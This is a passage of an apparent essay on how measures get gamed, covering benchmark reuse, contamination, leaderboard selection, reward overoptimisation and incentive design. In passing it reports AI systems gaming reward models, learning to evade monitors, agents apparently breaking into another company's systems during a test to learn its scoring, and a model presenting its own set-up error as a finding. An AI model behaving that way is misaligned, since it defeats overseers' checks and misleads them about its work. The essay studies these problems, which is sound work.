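Selection can inflate a score even if every model is equally good. Imagine 100 models that would each get 80% of all possible questions right, and a test of 1,000 questions. The standard error of each score, or how far luck typically moves it, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), about 1.3 percentage points. If the models make their mistakes independently, the highest of the 100 scores is on average 2.5 standard errors too high, so the winner scores about 83%. On new questions, its score falls back to about 80%. The table gives the winner's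 average score for other numbers of models and questions.

| Equally good models compared | Best score on 1,000 questions | Best score on 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| 100 | 83.2% | 81.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.1% | 81.3% |

Real models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so luck usually separates them by less than this. The hospital avoids the problem if it uses its test data only once, but researchers who get a disappointing result usually change the program and test it again.

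### How a test wears out

Each time researchers change a model in response to its test score, they learn a little about the test's questions. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a contest has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers and reports the score of every entry. A contestant who hasn't read the questions sends in 200 sheets of random answers and keeps the 100 or so that score above 50%. For each question, the contestant then submits whichever answer most of those sheets gave. This combined sheet will score about 60%, compared with about 54% for the best of the 200 random sheets. On questions the contest hadn't scored, the same method would get only 50%.

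In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described Thresholdout, a method that makes held-out data reusable by limiting what each test reveals. An analyst can study the training data freely but has to ask a program about the held-out data. If a rule is right on 74% of the training data and 73% of the held-out data, the program returns 74%, which the analyst already knew. If the held-out figure is only 61%, the program adds random noise and returns, say, 62%. The analyst learns that the rule has failed but very little about any single held-out answer.

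The guarantee holds no matter how the analyst chooses the rules. In one simulation, Dwork's team created 10,000 variables unrelated to the labels. An analyst who used ordinary held-out data to help pick 500 of them seemed to predict the labels with about 63% accuracy, while Thresholdout correctly estimated the accuracy at about 50%. The protection eventually runs out because every noisy answer uses up part of a fixed budget.

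Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's method, the Ladder, suits public contests. The leaderboard shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set step, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a step of three points, the contestant with the random sheets would start near 50%, would probably see the score rise once, to about 53%, and would then almost certainly see no further change. The contestant therefore couldn't tell which of the other sheets had scored above 50%. Honest teams lose information too, since a team that improves its model by one point sees no change and may drop a good idea.

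Repeated use of a test did less damage in the 2010s than these examples suggest. Researchers spent most of that decade competing on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test for it by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept almost the same order, and improvements on the old photographs carried over fully to the new ones. If researchers had mainly been learning the quirks of the old test, the most recent models should have lost the most accuracy. Recht's team thought accuracy fell probably because the new photographs were slightly harder.

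Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year about 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. Kaggle shows contestants their scores on one part of the test data and uses another part for the final ranking. The two sets of scores mostly agreed. Contestants were evidently trying to build better models, which reveals a test's answers less efficiently than submitting random guesses does.

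### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on text from much of the web, which includes published benchmarks and discussions of the answers. A model's training data can therefore contain the test later used to evaluate it. Researchers call this problem *contamination*, and neither Thresholdout nor the Ladder addresses it.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in some field but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test. It scores 70%, because it gets all of that quarter right and 60% of the rest. A better model that can solve 65% and has memorised nothing scores 65%, so it appears worse. A longer test tends to reduce the effect of luck, but it doesn't reduce this advantage if the same share of the questions has leaked. Deleting exact copies of the questions from the training data helps, but it misses translations, paraphrases and solutions posted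 without the question.

Contamination helped discredit SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark. It consists of 500 real problems that people reported in open-source software. A model has to change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes, but the original programmers' fixes are public. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped select the problems in 2024, stopped reporting scores on them and advised other developers to do the same. It had found that leading models, including its own, could reproduce some of the original fixes or other details of the tasks from memory.

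OpenAI also examined 138 of the problems that one of its models often failed, and judged that at least 59.4% of them had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Some tests required the new code to use a particular name that the description never mentioned. A programmer would have to guess the name, so these tests favor models that remember the original fix. The faulty problems make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, so a score well above 84% may reflect memory as well as skill.

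Replacing an old benchmark with a new one may not help for long. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found that 29 were highly *saturated*, meaning that the best models' scores were too close to tell the models apart reliably. This was true of 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old. With so few benchmarks, the difference could be chance, but many of the new ones evidently didn't stay informative for long. The survey also describes LiveBench, which draws its questions from recent sources so that models are less likely to have met them in training.

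### Choosing what to publish

A developer can also gain by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. The main dispute about this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, leaving ties aside.

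*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied records of about two million of these contests. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4, while academic laboratories had tested none. Companies didn't have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release. To measure the advantage this gave, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models from other companies or laboratories between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

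LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the 17-point difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that may publish whichever score is higher can use that noise to raise its published score.

They also disagreed about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which testing 10 or 20 variants raised the best score by 50 to 100 points. LMArena replied that this result depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated that a company would gain about 11 points after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports a figure of this size. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about six points, so the highest score among 50 identical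 variants would be about 14 points too high.

LMArena adds that even this gain disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. New votes remove the effect of luck, but not any advantage from choosing the variant that best suits the site's visitors, who may like a chatty style or heavy formatting more than other users do. LMArena sees such selection as useful because it helps companies find their best models. Whether it is useful depends on how well the visitors' votes reflect what a model's eventual users need.

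Singh and colleagues tried to show that a developer can tailor a model to Chatbot Arena. They trained models on mixtures of data and found that raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks hardly improved. LMArena objected that the result is weak evidence about real votes because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. The experiment shows that tailoring is possible, but not how much it would help a model on Chatbot Arena itself.

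In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Arena score for a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation. The public could download only a different version, which ranked about 30 places lower when LMArena tested it.

Several members of Singh's team work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and the team discloses this in the paper. LMArena says its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone, including Cohere, which tested nine such models in early 2025. The programmer Simon Willison thought LMArena left the most interesting point out of its early replies, which was that companies could hide the scores of the variants they dropped.

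If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had collected 2,000 new votes. According to its *Leaderboard Policy*, LMArena has also kept a public log of changes to its methods since September 2025. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. Publishing every score seems the better remedy, because readers could then judge how much a winner's score depended on the number of attempts. However, companies might move their early tests where nobody else could see the results.

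Even for a single model, a developer can choose how to run the test. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports two results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The model scored 100% with the software the provider used to connect it to the games and 70.3% with the standard software. Both scores are real, so a reader needs to know which software produced the one a company advertises.

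### Rewards kept out of training

Developers can hold back a reward from training, as well as a set of questions. If they train a model on one measure of quality and check it with a better one, they can see when the two diverge. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton did this in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate its judgments. They then optimised a language model's answers for a small reward model's score, and scored the same answers with the large one without using those scores in the optimisation.

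The small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For the simplest method, in which a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the best, the large model's score roughly followed

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, α is the initial benefit of selection, and β is how quickly that benefit wears off. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of 10 answers gives a score of 0.83, and picking the best of about 150 gives the maximum of 1. Picking the best of 10,000 gives 0.81, slightly worse than the best of 10. Wang and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to strong optimisation pushing a model towards answers unlike those its evaluator learned from.

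Larger reward models delayed the decline and gave a higher peak. A developer could use a curve like this to decide when to stop training, or whether a better reward model would be worth its cost. But the experiment used a large reward model in place of human judges, so it shows how two measures diverge but can't show exactly when people would start to object.

A monitor for bad behaviour can lose its value when developers use its verdicts to train models, because the models may learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better. Keeping the scoring method secret may not prevent gaming. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems during a test seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

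### Benchmark scores and real work

The research group Epoch AI measures commercial models in both ways. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI also gives models tasks from its own work, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and its staff grade the results by hand against the standard they expect of a colleague.

In October 2026, the index and the work tasks agreed reasonably well. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). On the work tasks, each model met 65% of the graders' requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

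The next versions of the two models, released in November, again scored nearly the same on the index. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. A buyer who looked only at the index would have thought the two models were interchangeable. None of the six models Hong tested met Epoch's standard for an employee on any of the tasks.

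Hand grading can detect faults that a benchmark with fixed answers would miss. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their text limit so low that 22% of attempts produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An expert can see at once that this is a mistake in the set-up, but writing an automatic test for it in advance would be difficult.

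The 17-point gap doesn't prove that OpenAI trained its model to do well on benchmarks. Hong and colleagues say that developers sometimes do this, and compare it to teaching a high school student to the SAT. But they also found that models did better at clearly defined tasks than at ones that need judgement, and benchmarks contain more clearly defined tasks because they are easier to grade. An index can also hide differences even if every score in it is sound. In October, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167, and the overall figure didn't show either result.

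Another test of realistic work produced a different ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own set of 206 tasks, which includes chip design, biology and law, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. Mowshowitz notes that Astra's gains were concentrated in the more scientific fields. Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation, and a company that designs chips might reasonably trust GDPx more. Together, the results suggest that buyers should test models on their own work instead of looking for a better general ranking.

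Such tests take skilled people's time, and they also become less informative as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the evaluation informative about the tasks they have not. It also lowers the average score, so an improved model may appear not to have improved unless the evaluators run older models on the revised set.

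### Private tests and outside checks

Keeping the questions secret helps prevent contamination but makes errors harder to find. OpenAI was able to find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because it could read the tests. If a private company had kept those 500 problems secret, outsiders would have seen only the scores and might have taken failures on impossible questions as evidence of weak models.

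*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "private evaluators" for organisations that hide some or all of their methods. The term covers Chatbot Arena, where the public supplies the prompts, and Scale AI, which writes its own tests. Scale AI sells training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in some of the companies it ranks. Even an evaluator with no such interest could quietly drop a question that a favoured model answered badly.

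Test questions kept secret from the public can still reach the developer, because an evaluator testing a model that runs on the developer's computers has to send the questions there. Singh and colleagues point out that companies hosting their own models can collect every Chatbot Arena prompt sent to them, and that entering more variants brings in more prompts. In their trial, going from one variant to three raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. A contract can forbid a developer from keeping test questions, but outsiders can't easily check that the developer complies.

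A developer that pays for a benchmark can also gain access to it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned, and received most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know this at the time. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems and that Epoch was holding some back to check. The arrangement may have been honest, but other companies couldn't confirm that from OpenAI's scores.

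A sensible compromise is to write one set of questions, divide it at random and publish half. Outsiders can look for faults in the published half, and comparing scores on the two halves shows whether models have memorised the published one. Suppose each half has 500 questions and a model scores 90% on the public half and 80% on the private one. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so a ten-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. A three-point gap could easily be, and larger halves would make gaps that small easier to detect. The method resembles Koretz and Béguin's audit questions, except that random division means neither half should be systematically harder.

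The evaluator should let an independent reviewer read the private half and should publish it once a replacement is ready. Neal's problem with school tests is that when the questions change, nobody can tell whether the pupils have improved or the test has become easier. An evaluator of machine learning models can avoid this problem by keeping last year's models and giving them this year's test. A school can't do the same because last year's fifth graders are now a year older.

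## Uncertain measures and weaker incentives

A designer who can't find a better number, a workable condition or an independent check can still make gaming less rewarding, either by leaving people unsure what will count, so that they can't concentrate on it, or by attaching less money to the number. But these methods also make honest work riskier or less well paid.

### Hidden patrols

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares testing pupils with catching speeding drivers. A test covers only some of what pupils should know, just as patrols cover only some of the road. Suppose police can patrol 10 of a road's 100 miles, and the fine for speeding on a patrolled mile is $300. Drivers face an expected fine of $30 per mile of speeding if they don't know where the patrols are, but if they do know, they are sure to be fined for speeding on the 10 patrolled miles and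 can speed on the other 90 without being fined.

The table gives the number of miles on which drivers obey the limit.

| What speeding on a mile is worth to a driver | Patrols hidden | Exact miles announced | Patrols hidden within an announced 70-mile stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 100 | 10 | 70 |
| $40 | 0 | 10 | 70 |

Hidden patrols deter everyone when speeding is worth $20 a mile to drivers and nobody when it is worth $40. At $40, the police do better to announce exactly where they are, because that at least protects 10 miles. They do better still to announce only that the 10 patrols are somewhere in a 70-mile stretch, where the expected fine is about $43 a mile, just enough to deter speeding. But the police need a good idea of what speeding is worth to drivers, because if it is worth $45 a mile, announcing the 70-mile stretch deters nobody.

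For schools, Lazear concludes that pupils who find learning hard should know exactly what the test requires. If anything in the syllabus might come up, they may decide studying isn't worth the effort and learn nothing, which is worse than learning only the tested part. More able pupils learn more when the requirements are vaguer. Neal's unpredictable tests for judging teachers could therefore suit some classes better than others.

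The service firm could use the same logic for spot checks. In the two hours it takes to push a contract through, a salesperson gains $15 more than careful selling would have earned. If the firm phones a random third of customers and withholds the $50 commission whenever it finds that the salesperson pressured them, the expected loss is about $17 and pushing stops paying. With a penalty of $200 it would need to phone only 8% of them. (Both figures assume that the call always reveals the pressure.)

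### Air pollution between readings

When people can predict a check, they may behave well only while it lasts. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) found this pattern in American air quality. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitors to decide whether counties meet the legal limits on particle pollution. Many monitors run only every sixth day, and the EPA publishes the dates a year ahead.

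Zou used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution near these monitors was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the limit, and almost vanished after a period of clean air. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared where a monitor had been retired. Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, so another explanation is hard to find.

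Local governments probably helped coordinate the reductions. They face penalties if their county breaks the limit, and in 346 cities and metropolitan areas they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue a public warning asking residents to pollute less.

Pollution seems to have fallen on monitored days without rising on the others, so the schedule did not make the air worse. But it made the record misleading, because a county near the limit could look cleaner than it was and avoid stricter controls. Unpredictable dates would have made this harder, but the EPA chose a fixed calendar partly because a random one costs more to administer. Because state and local agencies run the monitors, the EPA would also have had to hide the dates from the people who change the filters. Daily monitoring would remove the problem, but the EPA estimates that it costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared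 with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day. For some 600 sites, the difference is about $12 million a year.

### Unknown weights

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study their whole subject if they couldn't tell which part the examiners would choose. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when similar uncertainty helps an employer. In its model, workers know what the employer will measure but not how much each measure will count.

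The language school, which values writing and speaking equally, illustrates this. Suppose a teacher has 100 hours, and each hour spent on a skill adds a point to that skill's test. If the school pays $10 for a point on either test, the teacher earns $1,000 however they divide the time. A teacher who finds writing even slightly easier to teach will teach only writing, and the school doesn't know which teachers those are. Now suppose the school promises to toss a coin at the end of the year to choose one test, and to pay $20 a point on that test and nothing on the other. Teaching only writing would earn $2,000 or nothing. Dividing the hours equally would earn $1,000 either way, which a teacher who dislikes risk will prefer.

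Most teachers would still put slightly more effort into the easier skill. This would expose them to some risk, which the school would have to pay them more to accept. Ederer and colleagues show that for every random formula, some published formula produces the same total effort at less risk. The random formula's advantage is that it balances effort between the skills better.

They find that this advantage is more likely to outweigh the drawback when workers only slightly prefer one task, when they strongly dislike risk, and when neither task is much use to the employer without the other. It is also more likely to do so when errors in measuring the tasks are small or tend to go in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel out if an employer pays equally for both tasks, and an employer who pays mainly for one loses this benefit. A published formula is always better if the employer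 already knows which task the worker prefers, if workers hardly mind risk, or if balance isn't important enough.

Uncertain weights do little to stop people from faking results. Ederer and colleagues describe how American law schools responded to the published formula behind the *U.S. News* rankings. Some cut full-time enrollment to raise their full-time students' median test score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. Hiding the weights might lead a school to spread its efforts more evenly, but creating such jobs would still improve its score in any ranking that gives employment some weight.

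### Secrets and later decisions

A designer can also hide the measure itself. Manheim thinks this works when people understand the goal but can't guess the metric. For example, pupils can prepare for an algebra test without seeing the questions, but they have no reason to study anything in particular if they don't know which subject the test will cover.

Secret metrics also become known over time. If the service firm paid a quarterly bonus on an undisclosed measure, its staff would compare payments and soon notice that the people with the most renewals got the largest bonuses. Managers who know the metric may share it, especially if their own pay depends on the results. Manheim therefore considers a secret metric most useful when the designer uses it once and then changes it, as examiners do with their questions.

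Another option is to publish a list of measures but choose their weights after seeing the results. Suppose the firm says that bonuses will depend on renewals, complaints and a customer survey. At the end of the year it discovers that some salespeople filled in the survey themselves, so it gives the survey no weight. Staff who expect this have less to gain from cheating. Ederer and colleagues note that choosing the weights later can also encourage balanced effort, much as the coin toss does.

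But a manager with this power could also drop a measure because a colleague they dislike did well on it. Manheim suggests explaining the procedure in advance, allowing changes only to measures on a published list, and giving the decision to someone with no stake in the outcome. Staff would still not learn what counted until the end of the year, which makes it harder for them to improve.

A random draw prevents favouritism if the designer commits to it in advance, but it can still seem unfair. Under the language school's coin toss, a teacher who spent 60 hours on writing and 40 on speaking might earn $1,200 while a colleague who did the reverse earned $800, even though the school values their work equally.

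### Rubrics with missing criteria

Developers of language models have also tried random omission. When a question has no single right answer, they often give an AI judge a rubric, or list of criteria, and reward the model for the weighted share of criteria its answer meets. The model can learn tricks that work on almost every question. For example, opening with a bulleted summary may satisfy the criterion "well-organized" whatever the summary contains.

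In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a new random selection of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They scored all the model's answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores were comparable. They always kept at least three criteria and used complete rubrics for evaluation.

To detect hacking, they used two judges. GPT-4o mini set the training reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, costs about 20 times as much, too much to grade every answer in training. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the model's answers to questions that were not in the training data. On medical questions, without any omissions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's score kept rising to 72%. If GPT-4o mini were simply too generous, its scores would always be higher, but the two sets of scores would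 still rise and fall together.

The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model tested, Qwen3-8B.

| Criteria left out | Medicine, best score | Medicine, average late in training | Science, best score | Science, average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

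Leaving out criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell by 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and by 16.4 points with half of it. The two rubrics' best scores were much closer than their late scores, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would have gained little from the method, though finding the peak requires the expensive judge.

In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than leaving out none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. Nearly every figure comes from a single training run, so the differences of one or two points in medicine could be due to chance. The science result is more convincing because both settings also helped two smaller models.

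Repeated criteria weaken the method. One medical rubric, on a common elbow injury in young children, has more than one criterion requiring the ages at which the injury is most common. If three criteria repeat the same requirement and each has an even chance of removal, the requirement disappears only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues also tried removing similar criteria together, which raised the late scores by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

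Ederer's model can't explain the improvement. The teacher in that model divides the hours equally to avoid the risk of earning nothing, but this training method has no built-in risk aversion. Random omissions, averaged over many steps, leave the relative rewards for different answers roughly unchanged. Yang and colleagues suggest, only as an intuition, that the added noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on a single criterion. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how secrecy affects people.

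### Paying less for the number

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) why an employer may prefer a plain salary even when it can measure part of the work perfectly. If two tasks compete for the same time and energy, a large bonus for the measured one draws effort away from the other, because the worker loses an hour's bonus for each hour spent on the unmeasured task. (In the model behind the distortion formula, effort on one task didn't make the other harder, so rewarding writing didn't reduce effort on speaking.) If the employer can't do without the unmeasured task, the best bonus may be zero.

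More often, the best bonus is small. Suppose a teacher works 40 hours a week and would spend 20 of them on tested skills without a bonus. Each dollar of bonus per hour moves one more hour to those skills. If pupils would learn most with 25 hours on tested skills, the best bonus is $5 per hour. A bonus of $15 per hour would leave only five hours for everything else.

At the service firm, careful selling produces 10 signatures a week and pushing produces 20, with $200 of discomfort. If the commission is b dollars, pushing pays better only when

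20b − 200 > 10b,

that is, when b is above $20. A firm that paid $15 would get careful selling without adding conditions, phoning customers or waiting a year. But the limit of $20 is twice the discomfort of pushing a contract, so a salesperson who felt no discomfort would push at any commission. Weak rewards work on people who already have some reason not to game the target.

Weaker incentives also give people less reason to work. The example assumes a 40-hour week whatever the commission, but a salesperson on $15 a signature might spend some of those hours doing very little. An hour of careful selling is worth $217.50 to the firm, and a week of pushing is worth $4,400, or about 20 hours of careful selling. Leaving pay aside, the salesperson could therefore waste almost half the week before the firm did as badly as it does with pushing. Cutting the commission makes sense here because pushing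 does so much harm. If gaming cost the firm only $500 a week, losing three hours of careful selling would outweigh the benefit of preventing it.

### Responding less to a number

Attaching weaker consequences to a number can also make it more informative. Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik show this in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022) for a decision-maker who relies on data that people can manipulate.

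Suppose a lender wants to set credit limits according to how reliable its customers are, but sees only their scores. Customers can raise their scores with tricks, and they try harder when the score counts for more. Some are also better at it than others. In a simple version,

score = r + wg,

where r is the customer's reliability, g is their skill at gaming, and w is the weight the lender gives the score. Suppose r and g are unrelated and both have a variance of 1. The lender can correct for the average amount of gaming but can't tell who did more of it. The average squared error in its estimates of reliability is then (1 − w)² + w⁴.

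| Weight on the score | Variation in scores that reflects reliability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

A lender that kept refitting its formula to the latest scores would settle on a weight of 0.68 on the scores. It would do better with 0.59, because customers would game the scores less and the scores would be more informative. Taking the scores entirely at face value would be as bad for the lender as ignoring them.

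The lender has to commit to the lower weight. Once customers have responded to 0.59, the weight that best fits their scores is 0.74, so the lender will want to use the scores more heavily than it promised. Customers who expect this will game more from the start. The argument also depends on customers differing in their skill at gaming. If they all inflated their scores by the same amount, the lender could subtract that amount.

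### Reaching a standard

An employer can also stop rewarding gains in a metric beyond a certain point. Herbert Simon called seeking a good enough result, instead of the best possible one, *satisficing*. In Manheim's example, a bonus for reaching a sales target is less likely to encourage aggressive tactics than a reward for selling as much as possible.

Suppose the service firm pays $500 a week to anyone who signs at least 10 contracts and nothing for further signatures. Signing 10 contracts takes 40 hours of careful selling or 20 hours of pushing customers, which the salesperson dislikes as much as losing $100. A salesperson who has to stay at work for the full 40 hours will sell carefully, but one who can go home early will push if 20 free hours are worth more than $100 to them. The standard removes the reward for extra signatures, but salespeople may still have a reason to take shortcuts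 to the first 10.

The level of the standard matters at least as much. A salesperson who must sign 12 contracts in a 40-hour week has to push four of them, and one who must sign 15 has to push 10. Wells Fargo set standards that its staff often couldn't meet honestly.

A standard that is too low, by contrast, doesn't reward improvement once it is met. Manheim describes climate legislation under which countries that met their targets had no reason to cut emissions further, and could transfer surplus credits to countries that had missed theirs. A tax on every tonne emitted would have kept rewarding cuts. Standards suit goals where exceeding the target is of little use, such as keeping a fridge cold enough for vaccines.

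### Doing without measurement

The historian Jerry Muller goes further in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), objecting to what he calls metric fixation, the belief that organisations should replace judgement with measured performance and attach rewards to the results. Manheim quotes his conclusion: "Not all problems are soluble, and even fewer are soluble by metrics."

Collecting figures takes time from the work. Rewards can discourage people who already cared about doing the work well, and may attract others who care mainly about the reward. Manheim cites research by Imran Rasul and colleagues that found autonomy more effective in civil services than extensive measurement. Even publishing results can do harm. Ederer and colleagues cite evidence that public report cards led some American hospitals to avoid very sick patients, and that patients were worse off as a result.

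Manheim's rule is to give up a metric when it does more harm by distorting incentives than good by improving them. But an organisation that drops a metric still has to decide whom to promote. If programmers rate one another's work, they may give a bad rating to hasty code that a line count would reward. Ratings encourage flattery, though, and they also encourage backstabbing when one person's bonus comes out of another's.

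These arguments are stronger against tying rewards to numbers than against collecting them. The American bank that paid its loan officers for volume needed its default records to discover the mistake.

### The four-hour target

Fear of gaming can also lead designers to give up large benefits. England's health service required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and lowered the share to 95% in 2010. Hospitals responded in ways that looked like gaming. Departures from the emergency department rose sharply just before four hours and dropped just after, and patients reportedly waited in ambulances outside so that the clock would start later.

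In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye used the distribution of waiting times on either side of the spike to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target. They estimated that the target cut affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes on average. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients to hospital wards. The extra tests and admissions cost money, and they suggest that the deadline influenced some medical decisions.

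Yet deaths among the affected patients fell by about 14%. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye compared patients with different conditions, and more crowded hospitals with less crowded ones, and concluded that the fall probably came more from shorter waits than from extra admissions. Every English hospital had the same target, so they had no hospitals without it to use as a comparison, and the result depends on their estimate of what would have happened otherwise. But if it is even roughly right, dropping the target because of the spike at four hours would have been a serious mistake.

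The target probably worked for the same reason as the cameras in Rajasthan's schools. Treating patients sooner was one of the easier ways to meet it, and delay itself was dangerous. Hospitals could distort the recorded wait, but they couldn't meet the target for millions of patients by keeping them in ambulances. The size of the spike shows how strongly hospitals responded to the target, but not whether patients were better or worse off.

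### What each device costs

Manheim recommends judging a metric by several qualities besides resistance to gaming, including fairness, trust, simplicity and speed of feedback. The table draws largely on Manheim's discussion of the trade-offs among them.

| Device | Resistance to gaming | Fairness and trust | Simplicity | Speed of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret metric | Good until people work it out | Low, because nobody can check the result | People may not know what to work on | Frequent feedback gives the secret away |
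| Random weights | Gaming pays less on average | Equal work can earn unequal pay | Harder to understand | No delay if the draw is early, but an early draw ends the uncertainty |
| Weights chosen afterwards | Designer can ignore a gamed measure | Depends on who chooses | Individual measures can stay simple | Slow |
| A standard instead of a maximum | No gain from gaming beyond the standard | Clear, but harsh on near misses | Easy to understand | Fast |
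| No measurement | No number to game | Depends on trust in managers' judgement | Simple | Depends on how often managers talk to staff |

Which drawbacks matter most depends on who uses the metric. Manheim thinks public authorities have a greater duty to be fair and to prevent corruption, while private firms often need quick feedback. A sales manager could reasonably keep the date of a spot check secret. But a government would have a much harder time defending a secret rule for closing schools, even if the secrecy reduced gaming.

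Simplicity can conflict with resistance to gaming even when everything is public. A complicated formula is harder to exploit, but its designer may miss its loopholes, and the people most likely to study it carefully are those who would gain most from exploiting it.

### Publishing the rules

The case for publishing a metric is strongest when the metric affects people who can't avoid it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) draws on computer security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design makes it harder to attack. But designers who rely on secrecy become overconfident, and they lose the help of outsiders who might have found the flaws before attackers did.

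Hall and colleagues apply this to AI systems that influence decisions about bail, child custody and health care. Outsiders can't fully understand how a system behaves if they can't see what it optimises for, and the metric itself may be biased. Some people argue for a right to know how such decisions are made, and the European Union's AI Act includes parts of that right.

Suppose a benefits office selects claims for investigation partly by how often the claimant has moved house. A woman who has moved three times to escape a violent partner can't object to this rule unless she knows about it. If the office publishes the rule, she can object, but fraudsters will also learn to stop reporting moves. Hall and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and know of no good parallel in security for a system that becomes less useful simply because people know how it works.

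A designer can often publish the rule and hide only the random draw. A well-designed cipher is public, and its users keep only the key secret, which they can change if someone steals it. In Lazear's example, drivers know the speed limit, the fine and the number of patrols, but not where the patrols are today. The benefits office could publish its criteria and use a lottery to choose some of the claims it investigates, so that no claimant could be sure of avoiding a check. Private test questions for AI models work the same way if the evaluator publishes what the test covers and how answers are scored.

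This arrangement doesn't protect a criterion that people can easily fake, such as a reported address. The lottery would still catch some fraudsters, and the office could compare the claims selected by lottery with those selected by the criteria to see whether house moves still predicted fraud. If they didn't, the office could drop that criterion and stop investigating people for moving.
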